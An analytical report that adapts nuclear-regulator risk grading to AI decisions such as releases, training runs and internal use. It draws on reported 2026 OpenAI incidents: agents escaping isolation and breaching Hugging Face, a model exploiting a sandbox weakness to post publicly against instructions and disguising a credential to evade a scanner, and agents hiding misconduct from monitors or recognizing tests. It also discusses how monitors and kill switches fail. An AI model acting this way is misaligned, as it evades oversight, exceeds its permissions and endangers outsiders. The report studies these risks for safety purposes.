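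In NRC's *737th Meeting Advisory Committee On Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* (2026), a staff engineer defined the risk of using a simulation as the likelihood that it is incorrect or misleading, combined with the consequences of relying on it. DG-1468, the draft guide to the regulation, is closer to V&V 40. As ACRS describes it, the rigor of the checks should depend on how important the simulation is to the decision and on the risk from errors in its results. The committee also wants the guide to state that "modeling and simulation" includes probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs), which would bring risk models under the same rule. The NRC still listed DG-1468 as a draft on September 8, 2026.

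For AI, the definition based on reliance is more useful for choosing a tier than the one based on how likely the model is to be wrong. A company can judge how much a decision relies on a risk model before checking the model, but estimating how likely the model is to be wrong depends partly on the results of those checks. AI risk models also have so little data behind them that nearly all would be rated fairly likely to be wrong.

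The NRC and its advisory committee, ACRS, disagree about how well this kind of grading works for new technology. The NRC argues that it could particularly help new reactor designs, because operators could improve their methods as data came in, without repeated full reviews. ACRS thinks it may be difficult for those designs because they lack the operating experience and test data that established vendors have. At the July meeting, committee member Bob Martin said that in his experience, AI tools used to write simulation software leave failed attempts in the code and work around them. He was not sure that anyone had enough data to grade such software by risk. Like designers of new reactors, AI developers can improve a risk model as they learn from use, but at the start they have little evidence to justify checking it lightly.

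For AI, the same risk model can need different levels of rigor depending on the two factors. If capability tests show that an AI model gives attackers no useful help, the company hardly relies on its estimate of how many attackers there are, so a rough figure is enough. If the model does help them, but the company argues that too few people will attempt the attack for this to matter, the decision depends almost entirely on the risk model.

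### Exposure, duration, detection and distance from a limit

"How bad a wrong decision would be" combines several factors that vary widely between AI decisions. It helps to consider them separately, though the breakdown here is this reference's own.

The number of people exposed affects both the size of the risk and how well a company can test for it. In the agent example, 1,000,000 runs a year led to 0.001 severe events a year, and 100,000,000 runs would lead to 0.1. A trial of 10,000 runs would produce only 0.1 unauthorised actions on average, so the company would have about a 90 percent chance of seeing none. A small trial therefore can't replace a risk model when the wider use will be thousands of times larger. The people exposed are all those the AI model could harm, and their number may have little to do with how many customers it has, because one attacker could injure thousands of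 people who have never used it.

Total risk grows with the length of exposure. In the misuse example, the added risk is 0.005 severe events a year, or 0.0025 over a six-month trial and 0.025 over five years. The five-year estimate is also less reliable, because attackers learn, defences improve and other tools change the baseline. A company that cannot end the exposure has to estimate risk over the longer period, despite the greater uncertainty.

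A company needs a better risk model before a decision if it would detect little of the resulting harm afterwards, because it can respond only to harm that it detects. Suppose it learns of one incident in ten. If five incidents occur, it has a 59 percent chance of hearing about none of them, so a clean record is weak evidence of safety.

AI decisions, like those about nuclear plants, should require a more rigorous risk model when the estimated risk is closer to the limit. If a company estimates that a decision would add 0.005 severe events a year and is willing to accept 0.1, the estimate could be too low by a factor of nearly twenty without changing the decision. The decision would change if the company accepted only 0.006 and the true figure were slightly more than 20 percent above the estimate.

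An uncertain estimate should count as closer to the limit. The NRC's 2026 package includes guidance that does this for the events that can start a nuclear accident. According to ACRS, operators would use traditional pessimistic methods for events with a frequency of at least 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, and realistic methods for those between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. They would generally not have to assess anything rarer. They would sort events by the upper 95 percent confidence bound on frequency, so an event with a best estimate of 5×10⁻⁷ and an upper bound of 3×10⁻⁶ would still need an assessment. ACRS considers the approach viable but suggests adding criteria for consequences, since the thresholds cover only frequency. AI developers would have the same problem if they dismissed a scenario as unlikely without asking how many people it could kill.

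### What reversibility does to the value of analysis

Reversibility matters because analysis is useful only if it could change what a company does. A simple calculation shows the effect. Suppose releasing an AI model is worth 10 units of benefit, and there is a 10 percent chance that the model is dangerous. A dangerous model has a 5 percent chance of causing a loss of 1,000 units, for an expected loss of 50, and a safe one causes no loss. The company can release the model without further analysis, or first pay for a perfect analysis that reveals whether it is dangerous:

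- release without analysis: 10 − (0.1 × 50) = 5 units
- release only if the analysis finds the model safe: 0.9 × 10 = 9 units

The analysis is therefore worth 4 units. This equals 0.1 × (50 − 10), because in one case out of ten the analysis prevents a release that would have brought in 10 units and cost 50. The company should pay up to 4 units for it, or more if it could reuse the results for later releases.

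If the company can withdraw the model quickly, limiting the loss to 100 units, the expected loss from a dangerous model falls to 5 units, less than the 10 units that the release is worth. On these figures, the company would release the model even if it knew the model was dangerous, so the analysis cannot change the decision and has no value.

The value of the analysis depends on the size of the loss as follows:

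| Loss if harm occurs | Better choice without analysis | Value of perfect analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Release | 0 |
| 200 | Release | 0 |
| 1,000 | Release | 4 |
| 2,000 | Either | 9 |
| 10,000 | Do not release | 9 |

If the loss would exceed 2,000 units, the company should not release the model unless it has done the analysis. Above that threshold, the value of the analysis stays at 9 units however large the loss, because instead of preventing a bad release, the analysis allows a good one in the nine cases out of ten in which the model is safe. When the stakes are very high, the burden is therefore on the company that wants to go ahead.

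Withdrawal helps only if the company notices the harm in time. Suppose it notices in half of cases, and the loss is 100 units if it notices in time and 1,000 if it doesn't. The average loss is then 550 units, the expected loss from a dangerous model is 27.5, and the analysis is worth 0.1 × (27.5 − 10) = 1.75 units. The analysis would be worthless only if the company noticed in time in at least 89 percent of cases. A developer that wants to do less analysis because it can withdraw a model should therefore have to show that it would detect the harm in time.

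The result also depends on whose losses the company counts. Suppose the harm causes 1,000 units of loss, but the company would bear only 100 and other people would bear the rest. The analysis is then worth nothing to the company, just as if it could withdraw the model, but it is still worth 4 units to everyone combined. This is a strong reason for someone other than the developer to set the required tier.

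Real analyses are also imperfect. If one identifies 70 percent of dangerous models but also flags 20 percent of safe ones, and the company releases whatever it does not flag, the expected result is 6 units, only 1 more than releasing without analysis. A careless risk model can be worth less than the effort it takes, so a company that needs analysis should not assume that any analysis will be good enough.

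All these results depend on the 10 percent and 5 percent figures, which would come from a rough risk model. The calculation shows which features make analysis more valuable, but a company can't use it to confirm that its own figures are right.

### Objections to grading

A company has to know roughly how large a risk is before it can decide how carefully to estimate it. It can start with a bounding estimate, as nuclear operators do, and refine it only if the bound is close to or above the limit.

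Under the NRC's proposed siting rules, before anyone does a detailed earthquake analysis, the operator assumes that a severe external hazard has caused widespread equipment failure and counts only the inherent chemical and physical properties of the radioactive material as protection. If the resulting dose at the boundary of the area around the reactor is below 25 rem, the reactor qualifies for a less demanding study of its site, and the operator doesn't need to know how likely the accident is.

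ACRS supports the approach but notes that the draft guidance does not make clear whether operators must account for a surge in the nuclear reaction that the shutdown system fails to stop. In some very small reactors, such a surge could have significantly worse consequences than a loss of cooling, so an operator that left it out could underestimate the worst-case dose.

AI developers are more likely to make this mistake. Ziosi and colleagues describe frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly for systems whose abilities depend on prompting and connected tools, and report that most organizations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. A bound is more reliable when it comes from a hard restriction on the system. For example, if an agent's only power is to spend up to $500 from one account, it can't lose more than $500, whatever goes wrong. Often there is no such restriction,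 particularly when the harm comes from information the model gives to strangers. A company doesn't need a risk estimate to discover that it can't defend a bound, and if it can't, it should move to Tier 2.

There are other alternatives to a bound besides a full risk model. In August 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked for comments on *Evaluations of Risk Assessments for Risk-Informed Decision-Making for Regulatory Applications* (2026), its draft guidance for staff who review probabilistic risk assessments and other systematic risk evaluations.

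Developers could also avoid rigorous analysis by splitting one decision into small steps. Suppose a company plans to increase its agent's use from 1 million to 100 million runs a year, in steps of 5 million. Each step adds only 0.005 severe events a year, but the whole plan adds about 0.1. Choosing the tier for the largest use the company already plans would prevent this.

However, staged releases are a sensible way to learn about a risk, and a rule that treated every trial as a full release would discourage them. A company should be able to start with a small stage on a lighter analysis if it can reverse that stage and will not expand until it has reviewed the results. If it has already promised customers the full service by a certain date, the stages are unlikely to affect its decision and should not lower the tier.

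A developer might also treat each step as a copy of the previous one and reuse the old analysis. The NRC deals with a similar problem in its proposal for simpler quality-assurance rules, which would apply only to plants that follow an existing reference plant, with no changes to the classification, design, construction or operation of the equipment in its licensing basis. ACRS has suggested that the agency reconsider this limit, partly to spare suppliers from running several quality programs. For AI, the strict version seems safer, so a company should reuse an analysis only while the model, its tools, permissions and safeguards remain the same.

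When a company compares the risk before and after a step, it should also use the same method of analysis for both. In 1997, NRC staff rejected comparisons between the results of two different methods as a basis for decisions under 50.59. Suppose a pessimistic risk model gives 0.02 severe events a year before an expansion, and a more realistic one gives 0.015 afterwards. The risk seems to have fallen by 0.005, but if the realistic model would have given 0.005 before the expansion, the risk has risen by 0.01.

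Under the two-factor method, developers can also avoid a high rigor requirement by claiming that the risk model carries little weight in the decision. A company might say that it relies on tests of its safeguards and includes the risk model only as background. Suppose the tests show that the safeguards block 90 percent of dangerous requests. The company still relies on the risk model to judge whether the remaining 10 percent is acceptable, because the model supplies the estimates of how many such requests there will be and how much harm each could cause.

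A reviewer can check a company's claim that it relies little on its risk model by asking whether the other evidence would justify the decision on its own. That evidence also has to be independent. If the capability tests, the safeguard tests and the risk model all assume that attackers will use no better tools than the testers had, an error in that assumption could undermine all three. A company that wants to rely less on its risk model can collect other evidence or restrict the use of the AI model until a weaker case is enough.

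Taken literally, the two-factor method has a larger gap. It grades only the models a company chooses to use as evidence, so it can't be applied to a company that uses no risk model. This causes little trouble for medical devices and nuclear plants, because the regulator can refuse an application with too little evidence. But AI developers mostly approve their own decisions, so the test for AI has to be how much the decision needs a risk model, whether or not the company has made one.

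### The grading procedure

The procedure below is this reference's own synthesis of the nuclear and medical methods with the features of AI decisions described above. No regulator or standards body has adopted it. It requires the developer to state an acceptable risk, with its severity and probability. The factor of ten in step 2 is a working figure that leaves room for a tenfold error like the possible one in the agent example.

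1. Describe the decision, including how many people it could affect, how long it will last and which further steps the company already plans. State the baseline and the acceptable risk before estimating anything.
2. Make a Tier 1 bounding estimate of the harm that could occur before the company noticed and stopped it, including harm to outsiders. If the bound is no more than a tenth of the acceptable risk, Tier 1 is enough.
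3. If the bound is higher, or the company cannot defend one, ask an independent reviewer whether the other evidence would justify the decision without the risk model. If it would, Tier 1 is still enough.
4. Otherwise, build a Tier 2 risk model. If its whole plausible range lies on one side of the acceptable risk, use that result to decide.
5. If the range includes the acceptable risk, require Tier 3 unless the company can show that it would detect and reverse most of the severe harm. If it can show this, Tier 2 is enough for a limited first stage, and the company reviews the results before expanding.
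6. If the company cannot reach the required tier, it reduces the number of people exposed, shortens the trial or makes the decision easier to reverse, and then starts again from step 1. If none of these is possible, it does not go ahead.
7. Repeat the procedure before each expansion, and whenever the AI model, its tools, its permissions or its safeguards change.

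## Continuing a training run

Developers train a large model over weeks or months and save copies along the way, so they can stop at many points. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning (RL), which usually comes later, it attempts tasks, and the training software strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. Many of these tasks involve software tools, so the model acts as an agent long before anyone decides whether to release it.

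The risk of continuing a training run is measured against the baseline of stopping and keeping the latest saved copy of the model. Someone might steal that copy even if the run ends today. Continuing adds the risk from whatever the model does during the rest of the run. It also makes a theft more dangerous, because the stolen model would be more capable.

### Harm before release

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with safeguards reduced to show their full abilities. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the models got around the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that the agents came from a research model meant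 only for internal use, so a review required only before public releases would not have covered it.

OpenAI ran these tests to learn how dangerous its models were. A more rigorous risk model needs more such tests, and each one can expose outsiders to some risk. A company should therefore treat running a test with reduced safeguards as a decision that needs its own risk estimate, even if the test's purpose is safety.

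Theft of the weights is a different kind of risk. A thief has a model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and the developer cannot withdraw it. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of theft during a run, and the stolen model would add the 0.005 severe events a year of the misuse example for five years:

- 0.01 × 0.005 × 5 = 0.00025 severe events

Once the theft has happened, stopping the run does nothing to reduce this harm.

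### What the company cannot measure yet

During a training run, the company can test only the copies it has saved, but it has to decide about a model that doesn't exist yet. Suppose testers test a saved copy 100,000 times and see no unauthorised actions. They can say with 95 percent confidence only that the rate of such actions is below about 0.00003 per test, three times the figure in the agent example. By the time they finish, training may have produced a version that behaves differently.

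Test results may also differ from behavior in real use. OpenAI's December 2026 post *How we measure alignment* explains that a model may recognize a test and change its behavior to suit what it thinks the tester wants. OpenAI was surprised to find that models prone to this reasoning respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use. Such tests may therefore be more useful for ranking models than for estimating how often a model will misbehave, and a risk model needs that estimate.

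Capability forecasts have similar limits. In December, OpenAI proposed that developers show they have adequate safeguards before a model crosses each capability threshold. It would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company that relied on perplexity alone could therefore cross a threshold during an RL run without noticing.

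The company can do much of the work before it has these measurements. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends doing risk management before the final training run to minimize the burden. The company can write down the scenarios, choose the acceptable risk and test the containment in advance, then update the estimates that depend on the model.

### The construction permit

Nuclear regulators also make decisions about unfinished designs. An operator can get a construction permit based on a preliminary design, then apply for an operating license once the design is essentially complete. The NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance* (2026) explains that this allows a more limited safety review before construction, and that staff review the final design before issuing the operating license.

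The regulations do not require a PRA for the construction permit. If the applicant uses one, the NRC's *Content of Risk Assessment and Severe Accident Information* (2026) tells staff to check that the PRA is reasonably consistent with the maturity of the design. The applicant should identify the limitations of the analysis and plan how to address them. If a safety feature still needs research, the applicant must describe the research program, and the staff must be reasonably sure that the research will resolve the safety questions before construction is complete.

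The parallel fails because a reactor under construction isn't operating yet, so it can't have a core-damage accident. A model in the middle of an RL run is already acting, and the July breach shows that such a model can harm outsiders before release. The parallel is closer for pretraining without tools, where theft is the main danger.

Two parts of the nuclear procedure are still useful for AI. A company could list the questions it cannot answer yet, set a deadline during the run for answering each one, and stop the run if it misses a deadline. It could also analyze some parts of the system fully from the start. An applicant that wants the NRC to approve a design feature early must generally supply the detail expected for an operating license. Likewise, there is little reason to accept a preliminary analysis of a training run's containment, because the isolation, the monitoring and the means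 of stopping the run can stay the same while the model changes.

### Risk rate multiplied by duration

When a nuclear plant takes equipment out of service for repair, its CDF may rise for a few days. The operator can multiply the increase by its duration to find the added probability of core damage. For example, suppose a repair raises CDF by 3.65×10⁻⁵ per reactor-year for ten days:

- 3.65×10⁻⁵ × 10/365 = 10⁻⁶

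That is the threshold in NRC's *Maintenance Risk Assessments and Emergent Work Control* (2026), an inspection procedure that took effect in September. If the calculated risk is more than ten times lower than the threshold, inspectors should take that into account when they set priorities. This factor of ten resembles the one in the grading procedure. Operators that use these calculations to extend repair times must also track the cumulative risk over 52 weeks, so they can't consider each repair in isolation.

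The same calculation for AI can be badly wrong if the company uses the wrong rate. The agent example has 0.001 severe events a year, so a 60-day training run would seem to add only about 0.00016. But that rate assumes 1,000,000 agent runs a year, and an RL run might involve many more. With 50,000,000 agent runs and the same probabilities, the result is:

- 50,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.05 severe events

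This is about 300 times higher. For a training run, the company should count the agents' actions rather than the number of days the run lasts.

The rate can also rise as the model learns. Suppose it starts at 0.001 severe events a year and doubles each month. Over six months, the run would add 0.00525 expected severe events, but a company that multiplied the starting rate by half a year would calculate only 0.0005. A plant with a pump out of service doesn't tend to become more dangerous each week in the same way.

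The calculation also assumes that the extra risk ends with the temporary condition. This is broadly true when the operator returns a pump to service before an accident happens. But weights stolen or systems compromised during a training run may cause harm long after the run ends.

The NRC's rules for unexpected failures are easier to adapt. An operator must assess the risk promptly, but without delaying efforts to stabilize the plant. If it uses the risk calculation to extend the repair deadline, it must raise its risk estimate or take further precautions unless it is highly confident that the cause of the failure couldn't also affect the backups. Similarly, an AI developer would stop a suspect run before analyzing it. It would also treat a gap in one isolated environment as evidence that every environment built the same way has that gap.

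### OpenAI's record in 2026

In response to the July breach, OpenAI paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company used the time to strengthen its research environments and expand monitoring. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to study the model's behavior and check the safeguards.

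OpenAI also expected staff to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. It estimated that the monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the model output it covered.

On September 20, an OpenAI model in training gained limited internet access through a configuration error. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. The run was supposed to stop automatically but did not, and staff were confused about whether it should stop. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

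In October, OpenAI published the results of testing its expanded monitoring system on the recorded activity from July. The system raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The test is weaker evidence than the September incident, because OpenAI had expanded the system after July and already knew what had happened. Diario TI notes that the company published neither an independent validation of the test nor any detection rates. OpenAI also acknowledged that its monitors for this kind of misbehavior had not been active in the tests where the July incident began.

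In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that can cut off a research job's access to model output. OpenAI says this takes at most 35 seconds after an instruction to stop. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) adds that all requests for model output fail if Control Room itself is unavailable. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent results on Control Room's performance. The 35 seconds also begin only once someone or something has decided to stop the job, and that decision was part of the problem in September.

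These events bear on each term of the agent example, but none of them supplies a figure that an analyst could use directly:

| Term | Invented figure | What the 2026 record adds | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 1,000,000 a year | OpenAI monitors every RL run and evaluation of its most capable models | The number of agent runs |
| Chance of an unauthorised action | 0.00001 | Incidents occurred in both testing and training | How often agents ran without incident |
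| Chance that safeguards fail | 0.1 | Monitoring was inactive in July; in September it worked but the automatic stop failed | Rates of detection and successful stopping |
| Chance that an unstopped action is severe | 0.001 | The July agents damaged another company's security | A consistent measure of severity across incidents |

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November and described the July breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Even if a court accepted that count, calculating the chance of an unauthorised action per run would also require the number of runs. Eighty incidents in a million runs would be a rate of 0.00008, and the rate would be a thousand times lower if there were a billion runs.

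The September incident shows why the company should split the safeguard term into detection and stopping. Suppose monitoring detects 95 percent of unauthorised actions, and the company stops 95 percent of those in time. The safeguards then fail in about 10 percent of cases, which roughly matches the 0.1 chance of failure in the example. If the company stops only half of the actions it detects, the chance of failure rises to about 0.53, even if the alerts arrive quickly.

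Training may also make detection harder. If a model receives a lower reward whenever its written reasoning reveals misconduct, it may learn to hide the misconduct instead of stopping. OpenAI has seen agents do this, so it leaves the reward unchanged when a training example triggers the monitors. The precaution seems sensible, but the monitors could still catch a smaller share of misconduct later in a run than they did when measured early on.

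Diario TI reports that the agents in July also coordinated with each other. The agent example gives the expected number of severe events, but a company that treats its agents as independent could underestimate how bad the worst ones would be. One gap in the containment may let many agents through, and together they may do more harm than any of them could alone.

### The Preparedness Framework and training safety cases

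OpenAI's main policy for severe risks is its Preparedness Framework, which it last rewrote in April 2025. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability thresholds. A model at the High level could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and one at the Critical level could introduce unprecedented ones. A High model must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI deploys it. For a Critical model, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also requires such safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to deploy it.

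The Critical rule accounts for the danger that training itself can pose, but OpenAI may apply it too late. The company determined on August 7 that its Astra model might have Critical cyber capabilities, several weeks after the agents breached Hugging Face. A developer could apply the rule earlier by requiring safeguards whenever a model is likely to reach Critical before the next test.

Other developers besides OpenAI also have rules for this stage. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a report by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before the necessary safeguards are in place. It also lists timetables for testing, including during training. The commitments to halt depend on developers testing often enough to notice that a model is nearing a dangerous capability.

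In August, OpenAI promised to update the framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment. It does not appear to have published the new version by early December. OpenAI's *Safety*, its list of safety posts, shows no new version between October 7 and November 9. OpenAI released a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May, before the promise, and OpenAI (2026) describes it as explaining how the company's practices align with new laws.

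The most relevant proposal is OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28), which argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier RL run continues. Ideally, this would be a safety case covering technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of past misbehavior. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

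According to Raj, by November every research job in which a model acts as an agent had to be linked to an approved safety case. This goes further than the September proposal in one respect, since it covers evaluations as well as training. But a safety case need not estimate likelihoods, so OpenAI would still need a risk model to show whether the remaining danger was acceptable.

On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next. Frontier training now takes place without live internet access, which makes it less likely that an unauthorised action will reach outsiders, although the September model was also supposed to be offline. The whole training run takes place within the research stage, so a review between stages can't settle whether the run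 should continue. The safety case has to settle that, and the company has to revise it as the model changes.

### Which tier a run needs

No source assigns a tier to a training run, so the tiers below come from applying the grading procedure. Suppose a company is willing to accept 0.01 severe events from a run. Tier 1 is then enough if a pessimistic bound is no higher than 0.001. Take a small run in which agents work 10,000 times in an isolated environment. The analyst assumes a 0.0001 chance of an unauthorised action, ten times the figure in the agent example, and gives the safeguards no credit:

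- 10,000 × 0.0001 × 1 × 0.001 = 0.001 severe events

This run meets the limit for Tier 1 if a similar bound on theft keeps the total at or below 0.001. Many pretraining runs in which the model has no tools would also meet it, as long as the company can defend a low bound on the harm from theft. A run therefore needs only Tier 1 if it is routine, meaning that it is small or tool-free and is unlikely to produce a model more capable than those the company has already assessed.

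The same assumptions give 5 severe events for a training run with 50 million agent runs, so the company can no longer rely on a bound. A large RL run with tools on a frontier model should have a Tier 2 risk model before it starts, with measured rates for both detection and stopping, and a separate estimate for theft.

Tier 2 may show that the run needs better safeguards. With the figures from the agent example, the best estimate is 0.05, five times the acceptable limit of 0.01. The company could lower the estimate to 0.005 by reducing the chance that safeguards fail from 0.1 to 0.01. If the plausible range were then 0.001 to 0.03, it would include the limit, and the company would have to move to Tier 3 unless it could detect and reverse most of the severe harm.

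A company should not count the same safeguard twice here. If fast monitoring has already reduced the estimate to 0.005, the company needs other evidence that it could reverse the remaining harm, such as drills in which staff restore damaged systems and cancel exposed passwords. Theft is even harder to reverse because nobody can recall stolen weights. A run likely to produce a Critical model will therefore often need Tier 3, at least for the analysis of theft.

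OpenAI's August decision to hold its largest run while it learned from smaller ones fits the procedure well. It is unclear whether the company's current risk analysis would reach Tier 2, because it has not published the level of risk it considers acceptable, its detection rates or the number of agent runs.

The company should repeat the grading, and pause if the required tier is higher than the one it has completed, when:

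- the model gets new tools, permissions or network access
- test results improve faster than the company forecast, or come close to a capability threshold
- an agent gets past any layer of containment, even if it causes no harm
- monitoring or the means of stopping the run fails, or staff switch it off for a test
- the model shows signs of recognizing tests or hiding its reasoning
- the run grows beyond its planned size.

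Scheduled reviews are also necessary, because the risk may rise without any of these events. If it doubles each month, it will be about 18 percent above the last estimate after a week and twice that estimate after a month. Frequent reviews need not repeat the whole analysis if the containment is unchanged and only the model's test results need updating.

### Who could stop the run

At OpenAI, some critical alerts can pause a job automatically, and staff can stop one through Control Room. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on larger decisions about safeguards, but leadership can reject them. A board committee oversees those decisions. Four outside organizations began assessing OpenAI's work in November, including METR, which will examine the largest RL run. ITPro describes the four organizations' role as assessment and does not mention a power to stop training.

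More people should have the authority to stop a run than to restart it. Stopping a safe run wastes money and time, but letting a dangerous one continue may harm people outside the company. Any responder on duty should therefore be able to stop a run without first proving that an alert is genuine. Someone outside the training team should approve the restart, after checking whether the same fault affects other runs.

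Diario TI reports that false alarms prevent OpenAI from keeping round-the-clock alerts on for all its monitored work, and that only alerts about frontier training can wake a responder at any hour. The company is working on a safeguard that would pause activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. If it worked, this safeguard would address the kind of indecision that let the September run continue.

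Competition makes a long pause harder to accept. OpenAI says that its pause hurt its competitive position and that it didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks but told TechCrunch that the decision was unrelated to safety incidents. OpenAI wants common standards so that more cautious companies don't fall behind, but its December proposal doesn't specify how the limits would be enforced or what part governments would play. Until those questions are settled, the final decision to continue a run rests with the company that benefits from it.

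## Using a model inside the company

Employees often start using a new model before outsiders can. They may only ask it to summarize documents, which poses little danger to people outside the company, or they may run it as an agent that edits the code of live services, with credentials for the company's systems. The baseline for the decision to use a new model internally is doing the same work with the models the company already uses.

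### Fewer users, more privileges

A company has far fewer employees than customers, and it knows who they are. This removes most of the risk in the misuse example, although a malicious employee or someone with a stolen password could still use the model for an attack. The risk in the agent example goes up. A 0.001 chance that an unstopped action is severe might suit an agent that can reach only one customer's files. Suppose the chance is 0.01 for an agent that can alter production code:

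- 1,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.01 severe events a year

That is ten times the original estimate, or one severe event a century on average, although the model behaves exactly as before.

An agent may also gain more access than its user gave it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, alleges that swarms of experimental agents compromised the company's infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. The analyst should therefore base the severity figure on what an agent could reach after a break-in, as well as on its official permissions.

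The chance of an unauthorised action per run rises with the length of the run. Suppose an agent has a 0.00001 chance of taking an unauthorised action in each hour of work, and the company replaces a million one-hour runs a year with 10,000 runs of 100 hours each. The agents work for the same total time, so the expected number of unauthorised actions stays at about ten a year. An analyst who kept using 0.00001 as the chance per run would expect only 0.1.

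Safeguards are also less effective against an agent that keeps trying. If a barrier stops 90 percent of attempts and an agent makes ten independent attempts, its chance of getting through at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. The estimate would rise from 0.01 to 0.065 severe events a year. It would stay at 0.01 if the first blocked attempt suspended the run until a person reviewed it.

### The long-running model that OpenAI paused

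In 2026, OpenAI encountered this kind of persistence in a model it had designed to work alone for very long periods. It allowed limited, monitored use of the model inside the company, then paused access because of unwanted behavior. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes two of the incidents.

In the first, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in the isolated environment that was supposed to block outside access, then posted its result. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked.

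In the second incident, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised a credential so the scanner would not recognize it. It stated this purpose both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning.

OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this behavior. A risk model made beforehand could not have predicted either incident in detail, but to be useful it would have had to include:

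- conflicting instructions, since the first incident began with an ordinary contest rule
- the number of attempts an agent makes after a safeguard blocks it
- sequences of steps that look acceptable one at a time but lead to a result nobody would approve
- the length of the task, because OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs
- effects that outlast withdrawal. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other entrants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

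An analyst could have listed most of these by asking what a more persistent version of an existing model might do. Their probabilities would have been much harder to estimate without observing the model at work.

OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior, so companies should begin with limited, monitored use and be ready to pause it. This is sensible if the first failures are likely to be mild and the company is likely to notice them. In the contest, the model published a training method, which did little harm. A company needs a risk model to judge beforehand whether the same persistence could cause greater harm.

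Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added a monitor that reviews a run as a whole and can pause it. The company then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones, but it gives no rates. Like OpenAI's test on the recorded July activity, this one probably overstates how well the safeguards work.

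One of the missed actions was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on part of the computing cluster. The command timed out, so it had no effect. OpenAI rated the incident as low severity, but a risk model should also include what the command could have done.

When the monitor pauses a run, the user decides whether to continue. This helps with false alarms, but the user also wants the task finished, so a second person should review any alert about a potentially severe action.

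### What the law and company policies require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to internal use. Large frontier developers, which the law defines by computing power and revenue, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the framework must address the risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

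These developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), they must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they give the office in writing. The statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, provides a confidential channel for the summaries and requires reports of critical safety incidents to specify whether internal use was involved.

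SB 53 does not specify whether the assessment should be a risk estimate, an argument or a capability test. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess the risk, so a company could apparently comply with any of the three. The schedule may also be too slow for a model that is changing quickly, since a risk that doubles each month grows eightfold in three months.

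OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to comply with SB 53, combines all three. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control. It uses capability tests to place models in risk tiers, which are unrelated to the rigor tiers in this report. It also documents why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what conditions that justification might fail. The framework doesn't include the estimates or the probability of harm that OpenAI would accept.

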